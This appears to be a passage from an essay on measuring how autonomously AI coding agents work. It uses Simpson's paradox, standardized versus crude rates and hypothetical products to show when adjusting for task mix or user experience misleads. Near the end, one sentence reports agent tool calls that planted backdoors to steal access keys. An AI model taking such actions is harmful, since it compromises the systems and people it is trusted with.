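The design sacrifices realism. As on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks acts as the standard mix, and Jiang and Colditz caution that their findings don't show how deployed agents behave. The bigger obstacle is that autonomy rates also depend on users, who decide what to approve and when to interrupt, and the agents in these cohorts worked unsupervised. Researchers would have to add people to the experiment, and those people may approve actions more freely on assigned tasks in a test environment than they would with their own code.

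## When adjusting for task mix answers the wrong question

Standardized rates, paired requests and assigned tasks all compare products on equal work. But people who look up an autonomy figure often have a different question, such as how much an agent already does in their company with nobody involved. The table matches three common questions with the figures that suit them, using products A and B from the reversal example, where A leads by 10 points on each type of task but trails by 20 overall.

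| Question | Figure to use | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work more autonomously on the same task? | Rate for that task type, or a standardized rate | 65% | 55% |
| How much does it do without a person? | Crude rate and total count | 50% (500 tasks) | 70% (700 tasks) |
| What would I see with my own tasks? | Rates by task type, weighted by the reader's own mix | 75% | 65% |

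The first row gives quick edits and large refactors equal weight, and the last row is for a team whose work is 70% quick edits. All six numbers are correct, but B's 70% doesn't mean that B needs less help with refactors. B needs more, since it works alone on 30% of them and A works alone on 40%.

### The same table with opposite answers

An employer may also ask what would happen to its autonomy rate if its developers moved from B to A. The crude rates suggest a fall of 20 points, but the rates by task type suggest a rise of 10. Nobody can tell from the table which is right, because the answer depends on how the tasks came to be matched with the products.

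*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) uses a medical example to explain the problem. Of 80 patients, half took a drug, and 50% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the others. But untreated patients did better among both men (70% to 60%) and women (30% to 20%). Because the drug can't change anyone's sex, the separate comparisons for men and women are the right ones, and they show that the drug is harmful. It looked helpful overall only because men, who recover more often with or without it, were more likely to take it. Pearl then replaces sex with blood pressure, which the drug does affect. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with equal blood pressure hides the benefit, and the overall figures are the right ones.

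Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, discuss a version of Simpson's paradox in which one variable is renamed and every number stays the same. They stress that no statistical method can identify which case a dataset belongs to, so the analyst needs information from outside the data. Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011), in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled*, likewise trace mistakes to removing the problem from its causal context. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, argues that choosing between the adjusted and unadjusted figures means choosing which variables to adjust for, and that it is dangerous to rely on statistical criteria for that choice.

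Two such situations could produce the table for A and B. In the first, an employer assigns both the tool and the work. It gives A to a team that maintains an old system, where 80% of tasks are large refactors, and B to a team that runs a website, where 80% are quick edits. Type of work is a confounder because it influences both which product people use and how often the agent works alone. If the website team switched to A, its tasks would stay the same and its autonomy rate would rise from 70% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Adjusting for task mix correctly predicts this 10-point gain.

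In another company, the employer assigns licences for A and B at random, and developers decide what to give the agent. A handles refactors better, so its users hand them over. B's users do most refactors themselves and keep B for quick edits. The task mix is a mediator here, since the product changes the mix and the mix changes the autonomy rate. A developer who switched from B to A would start handing over refactors, and her autonomy rate would fall from 70% to 50%. The crude gap of −20 points is the whole effect of the switch. Kitagawa's formula splits it into +10 points from greater autonomy on the same tasks and −30 points from the harder mix. Standardizing removes the −30 points, even though the product caused them.

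A medical example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Hesslow (1976) has the same structure. Birth control pills promote thrombosis, a blood-clotting condition, through a chemical in the blood. They also help prevent it by preventing pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. To measure the pill's net effect, researchers shouldn't compare only women with the same pregnancy status. To isolate the effect of the chemical, they have to hold pregnancy fixed. Similarly, an employer who wants the net effect of A on its autonomy rate should let the task mix change.

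### When a standardized rate measures the effect of switching

The Encyclopedia gives a formula for calculating an effect from data without an experiment. For agents, it is direct standardization with the combined task mix of all the products as the standard mix:

Autonomy rate if everyone used the product = Σ (share of type k in all tasks) × r(k)

With one grouping variable, such as task type, the formula is valid under two conditions, which Pearl calls the back-door criterion. First, the choice of product must not influence the type of task. Second, comparing tasks of the same type must remove every link between the choice of product and autonomy other than the product's own effect. The second condition fails if, for example, users who prefer one product also supervise less on the same type of task, whichever product they use.

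The first condition explains why the reversal seems impossible. Pearl proves that an action which raises the chance of an outcome in every group also raises it overall, as long as the action doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. Moving the website team to A doesn't change its task mix, so its total has to rise. But when developers choose their own tasks, giving them A changes the mix, so their total can fall.

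An employer can run an experiment to answer either question. If it gives each developer a product at random and lets them choose their tasks, the difference in crude rates measures the whole effect. If it picks the product at random after someone has written down a task, the experiment measures the difference in autonomy on the same tasks. An analyst with only ordinary usage data has to argue for one of the two interpretations.

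### Whether users fit their tasks to the agent

For AI agents, the case against adjusting holds only if the product influences the task mix enough to matter. Appel and colleagues give a reason to expect some influence. They contrast their data, in which Claude's users choose the tasks, with tests by METR, a research organisation that gives AI models a fixed set of tasks. Users may avoid tasks they expect to fail, and they may bring harder versions of similar tasks when the model improves. A more capable model might therefore show no higher success rate in the usage data.

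Claude Code's history is consistent with this. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The value rose by 43% for sessions building software, 34% for operating it, and 32% for fixing it. Better models may have encouraged people to hand over larger jobs, but the users also changed over those months, and Anthropic calls the price estimates coarse. Standardizing over time by kind of work would keep any effect of larger jobs in the adjusted rate, while standardizing by value would remove it.

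There is equally good evidence that the task influences the choice of product. Anthropic's *Learning curves* reports that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, the most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every $10 increase in a task's usual hourly wage, the share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 on the API. People seem to choose a model to suit the task, although students may also avoid Opus to stay within their usage limits. Task type is then a confounder in comparisons between models, and adjusting for it is right.

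Both influences probably operate at once. In the example, the shares of quick edits differ by 60 points. If the products caused all of that difference, moving from B to A would lower the autonomy rate by 20 points, and if they caused none of it, the move would raise the rate by 10. If they caused a third of it, the move would reduce the share of quick edits by 20 points, which would lower the autonomy rate by 0.2 × 50 = 10 points and exactly cancel A's lead. No published data show how much of the difference between two agents' task mixes comes from the agents.

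Analysts can limit the product's influence by classifying the task before anyone picks a tool, for example from the ticket that describes it. Pearl warns that classifying early isn't enough on its own. Suppose two teams, one using product A and the other product B, each have 500 tickets on tidy code and 500 on messy code. Both products work alone on 80% of the tidy tickets and 20% of the messy ones. Team A labels all its messy tickets and half its tidy ones "large", while team B labels only half its messy tickets that way. Among large tickets, the autonomy rate is 40% for A and 20% for B. Among the rest, it is 80% for A and 60% for B. Both crude rates are 50%, which is the fair result, but adjusting for the label gives A a false lead of 20 points.

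Users can also fit the work to the agent by dividing it differently. Suppose users of products P and Q each have 100 refactors and 100 quick edits. P accepts whole refactors and works alone on 40% of them. Q can't handle a whole refactor, so its users split each one into five quick edits. Both agents work alone on 90% of quick edits.

| | Requests | Completed alone | Crude rate | Rate on quick edits |
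|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product P | 200 | 130 | 65% | 90% |
| Product Q | 600 | 540 | 90% | 90% |

Q looks far more autonomous than the other product by its crude rate, but the two tie after standardization because quick edits are the only task type with data for both. Neither rate reflects that Q's users planned the refactors themselves and wrote three times as many requests to get the same work done. An analyst would have to count the original jobs to see that.

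Appel and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in chat, where a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps. This may explain why success rates fall more slowly with task length on Claude.ai than on the API, where each record is a single exchange. The fitted success rate on the API drops to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, compared with about 19 hours on Claude.ai. Requests that cover one small step of a long job would distort autonomy rates in the same way as these success rates.

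A team that predicts its own results from its current task mix faces this problem as well. With 70% quick edits, the team in the opening table would expect a rate of 75% from A and 65% from B. If having A led it to hand over more refactors, until they made up 60% of its requests, its rate with A would be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%. That is lower than the 65% it expected from B, even though the team would be doing less of the refactoring itself. The team should therefore estimate each product's rate using the mix it expects to have with that product.

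### Who the users are

Standardization corrects only for the task types an analyst lists, which describe the work but not the users. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, and they also approve fewer actions individually. If they also prefer one product, their experience affects the product choice, the task mix and the autonomy rate.

Differences between their users could produce the table for A and B even if the products were identical. Suppose that, with either product, the agent works alone on 95% of quick edits and 45% of refactors for experienced users, and on 75% and 25% for newcomers. If experienced users bring three quarters of A's tasks of each type and one quarter of B's, A's rates are 90% and 40%, and B's are 80% and 30%. These rates match the table, but switching products would not change how often the agent works alone for any user.

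| How tasks and products came together | Effect of moving everyone from B to A | Figure that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer assigns both the tool and the work | +10 points | Standardized rates |
| Developers get a tool at random and choose tasks to suit it | −20 points | Crude rates |
| Experienced developers prefer A, and the products are identical | 0 | Neither |

The 20-point gap between newcomers and experienced users in this example is about as large as the gap Anthropic found in the use of full auto-approval, so a false lead of 10 points is realistic if two products attract very different users. The direction of the error depends on the measure. Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt it in around 9%. A product with many experienced users would therefore look more autonomous by auto-approval and less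 autonomous by interruptions, even if the software were identical.

Analysts can adjust for experience as well as task type, for example by comparing newcomers' refactors only with other newcomers' refactors. Splitting users into two experience groups doubles the number of cells, however, and time since sign-up reflects more than practice. In *Learning curves*, each additional year since sign-up was associated with prompts that take almost one more year of schooling to understand. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. Anthropic notes that these may be stable differences between people, since programmers, for example, may have been more likely to sign up early.

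Adjusting for user experience can also remove part of a product's effect. Anthropic's data don't include people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. If users stay with a product because it works well, it will have more experienced users than a worse one. Their experience is then partly a result of the product's quality, so comparing only equally experienced users would hide that advantage. Comparing the same people on both products avoids having to choose whether to adjust for experience, but few datasets allow it.

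### Controls that may remove an effect

In the data on coding agents, the number of commits is a control of this uncertain kind. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests with and without a human co-author, adjusting for the number of commits reduced Copilot's gap in merge rates by about a third. The figures fit two explanations. A colleague who joins in may add commits, and the extra work may get the change merged. In that case the number of commits is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the benefit of human help. Alternatively, Copilot may have opened a draft with one commit that everyone ignored. The abandoned draft would then explain the single commit, the missing co-author and the failure to merge, so the adjustment would be right.

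Grouping the pull requests by agent, as Yu and colleagues did first, is easier to defend. A project has usually chosen its agent before anyone adds a co-author line, and the agent affects both whether that line appears and how often its pull requests get merged.

Yu and colleagues add a third possibility, that developers put effort only into pull requests they already consider worthwhile, so a co-author indicates good work without improving it. Their other measure of involvement, based on the accounts that wrote and applied each commit, held up better when they controlled for commit count. Within every band of commit counts, pull requests with human accounts in both roles merged 25 to 49 percentage points more often than those with bots in both. Commit counts therefore can't explain this gap, but developers could still be choosing to get involved in the best pull requests.

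The same study looked at 233 repositories that used more than one agent. Merge rates were about 12 points lower after the second agent was added (95% interval 5 to 19 points). Yu and colleagues suggest that the new agent may have contributed weaker pull requests, in which case the first agent's work was no worse than before. Adjusting for which agent wrote each pull request would remove that part of the fall. This adjustment is right for judging the first agent, but a maintainer deciding whether to add a second one should leave it out, because any weaker pull requests would result from adding it.

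### The case for crude rates

Some questions about autonomy aren't about cause and effect. A security officer who asks how much agents do unsupervised wants a description of what happened, and the crude figures are enough for that. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, argue against Pearl that confounding can't explain every case of the paradox, and cite earlier work holding that some cases need no causal analysis. Bandyopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *The logic of Simpson's paradox*, also reject Pearl's account and conclude that there is no single answer to how to proceed. These objections don't weaken Pearl's argument when someone wants to know the effect of switching products.

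The best reason to publish crude rates is that they describe work that took place. A's crude rate is 50%, while its standardized rate of 65% describes a set of tasks that nobody gave it. Likewise, the older of the two invented countries had a crude death rate of 9.6 per 1,000 and a standardized rate of 5.0, and a health ministry planning care for dying people there has to plan for 9.6. A crude rate is also harder to manipulate, because the publisher doesn't choose the task types, the labelling model or the standard mix. They still choose the unit and the definition of human involvement.

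Anthropic's API figures show how a crude rate can be useful here. Counting single tool calls gives more weight to agents that take many steps, which is an advantage when measuring exposure to unsupervised action. Of roughly one million calls, about 270,000 appeared to have no human involvement and about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. A security officer would most want to know how many of the irreversible actions had no human involvement, but that can't be determined from these two counts.

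A crude rate per task can still misrepresent exposure, so the publisher should add a count of actions. Suppose a quick edit takes 2 actions and a refactor takes 40, whether or not a person is involved. B completes 700 tasks alone and A completes only 500, but 320 of A's are refactors.

| | Tasks completed alone | Actions in those tasks | Share of all the product's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 500 | 180 × 2 + 320 × 40 = 13,160 | 41% |
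| Product B | 700 | 640 × 2 + 60 × 40 = 3,680 | 38% |

A takes more than three times as many unsupervised actions as B, although its crude rate per task is 20 points lower. The count also gives every action equal weight, however serious it is. On Anthropic's scales from 1 to 10, a group of calls that planted backdoors to steal access keys averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, though some of the calls may have been tests. Calls that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk.

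Crude figures are no guide to which product to trust, because a high rate could come from a capable agent, from easy tasks or from users who don't check the work. If B's maker blocked large refactors, B's crude rate would rise from 70% to 80%, but B would complete fewer tasks alone (640 instead of 700) and work no more independently on any task.
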